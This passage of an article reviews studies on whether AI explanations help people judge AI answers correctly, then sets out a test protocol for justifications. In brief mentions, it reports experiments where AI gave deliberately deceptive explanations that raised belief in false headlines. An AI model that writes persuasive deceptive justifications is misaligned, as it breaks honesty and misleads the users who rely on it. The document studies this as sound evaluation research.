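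Another remedy is to make the weakest premise prominent. Instead of only "Yes, he got a C", a database could reply "Yes, he got a C, assuming that this is a graduate course." An administrator who knows that the assumption is false could then reject the answer without having to notice a missing step. None of these studies tested this remedy directly, but the fact-checking study came closest by showing some people reasons for uncertainty. They used fewer wrong predictions than people who saw reasons for the verdict, but also fewer right ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some found the explanations confusing, and the lists of matching and conflicting phrases were much harder to read than one plainly stated assumption. The remedy is plausible and easy to add, but it still needs its own test.

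### Why the results conflict

The same kind of explanation can help with one task and fail with another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested people on visual puzzles, where they chose the missing panel of a pattern, and on verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time in both comparisons below. "Corrected" means the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

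| Task and support | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations helped in both respects and raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. On the visual puzzles, no form of support did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. In a separate experiment with the puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation after that made people more confident but no more accurate.

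This is probably partly because verbal arguments are easier to check. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, but has to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. The explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so the quality of the writing may have mattered too. Each group in the table had only 20 people. Even in the best case, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

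The effect of an explanation also depends on what the user already knows. In Palod's experiment, people who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation, but only 61.5% with arguments for and against. People who thought they might be able to solve the problem given time judged 47.4% correctly with no explanation and 64.0% with the arguments. A two-sided explanation may therefore confuse someone who doesn't need it, although few people said they already knew the answer.

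Studies of deception seem to conflict on whether knowledge protects people. In Fan's experiment, people who said they were relying on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (4.47 versus 5.76). In Danry's, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe false headlines with deceptive explanations. One likely reason is that the experiments' questions measured different things. Knowing a particular fact lets people reject a false claim about it, but feeling well informed about the general topic may only make a plausible story easier to accept. A test should therefore include a few questions that check what participants know.

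Sources also produce mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Warren and colleagues point out that participants clicked on few of the links, and that the researchers had checked that the linked pages were accurate. Part of the benefit may have come from seeing a respectable source, which a system could also attach to a wrong answer.

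### A test protocol

The procedure below suits a designer who wants to know whether a justification is ready for real users.

1. **Collect the answers.** Use the system's own mistakes where possible, and add planted ones to cover false facts, wrong rules, missing steps and conclusions that don't follow. For the university database, one planted mistake could apply the graduate pass mark to an undergraduate course. Choose questions that people can't easily answer alone, because otherwise they don't need the justification. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes selecting questions on which people had both low accuracy and low confidence.
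2. **Check the answer key.** Danry and colleagues give "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement, and the explanation that it is bright orange as an example of deception. Flight recorders really are bright orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right.
3. **Set the mixture.** A test with half the answers wrong gives the most information about false acceptance for a given number of people, but it may make them unusually suspicious. Convert the results to the system's real error rate afterwards. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the number of correct decisions per 100 is 80 × (share of right answers accepted) + 20 × (share of wrong answers rejected).
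4. **Assign people at random to at least three groups.** One sees only the answer, one sees the justification, and one sees empty text of similar length. Give all of them the same access to sources. To test a remedy, such as arguments for both sides, add a group for it.
5. **Recruit enough people.** To detect a fall in false acceptance from 50% to 40% reliably, each group has to judge nearly 400 wrong answers. Since judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another, the real number is higher. Palod's groups judged about 100 each.
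6. **Ask for a decision and a reason.** Have people accept or reject each answer and, if they reject it, point to the premise or step they doubt. Offer "I can't tell" as a separate choice and report how often people use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people withheld an answer much less often when they could consult an AI, so a fall in that number is a result in its own right.
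7. **Record what people do.** Log how long they spend and which sources they open. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people in which those who relied too heavily on a faulty language model tended to copy whole paragraphs and to skip the step of understanding the task. Exclude people who clearly weren't taking part, but keep those who merely skimmed, because real users skim.
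8. **Report right and wrong answers separately.** Break the results down by kind of mistake and by what participants knew. Collect ratings of satisfaction and trust if they are useful for other purposes, but don't combine them with the main result.

Several patterns would be signs of failure:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by similar amounts | The justification persuades without informing |
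| Acceptance of both falls by similar amounts | It makes people suspicious in general, as the QED markings partly did |
| Empty text works as well as the justification | People respond to the presence of reasons and ignore their content |
| People reject wrong answers but point to the wrong step | They are guessing, or they dislike the conclusion |
| People catch contradictions but miss omitted steps | The justification hides a premise that it should state |
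| Ratings rise but discriminability doesn't | The text is pleasant to read and no easier to check |

A justification can also reduce false acceptance while making people reject more right answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that relying too little on a system can be as harmful as relying on it too much. The designer then has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is, preferably before seeing the results. Suppose that, for every 100 answers, a new justification prevents three false acceptances but causes nine wrongful rejections. It is worth using only if a false acceptance is more than three times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. That could easily be true of a drug dose, where a wrongful rejection may only lead to a phone call to a pharmacist, but it is unlikely for a song recommendation.
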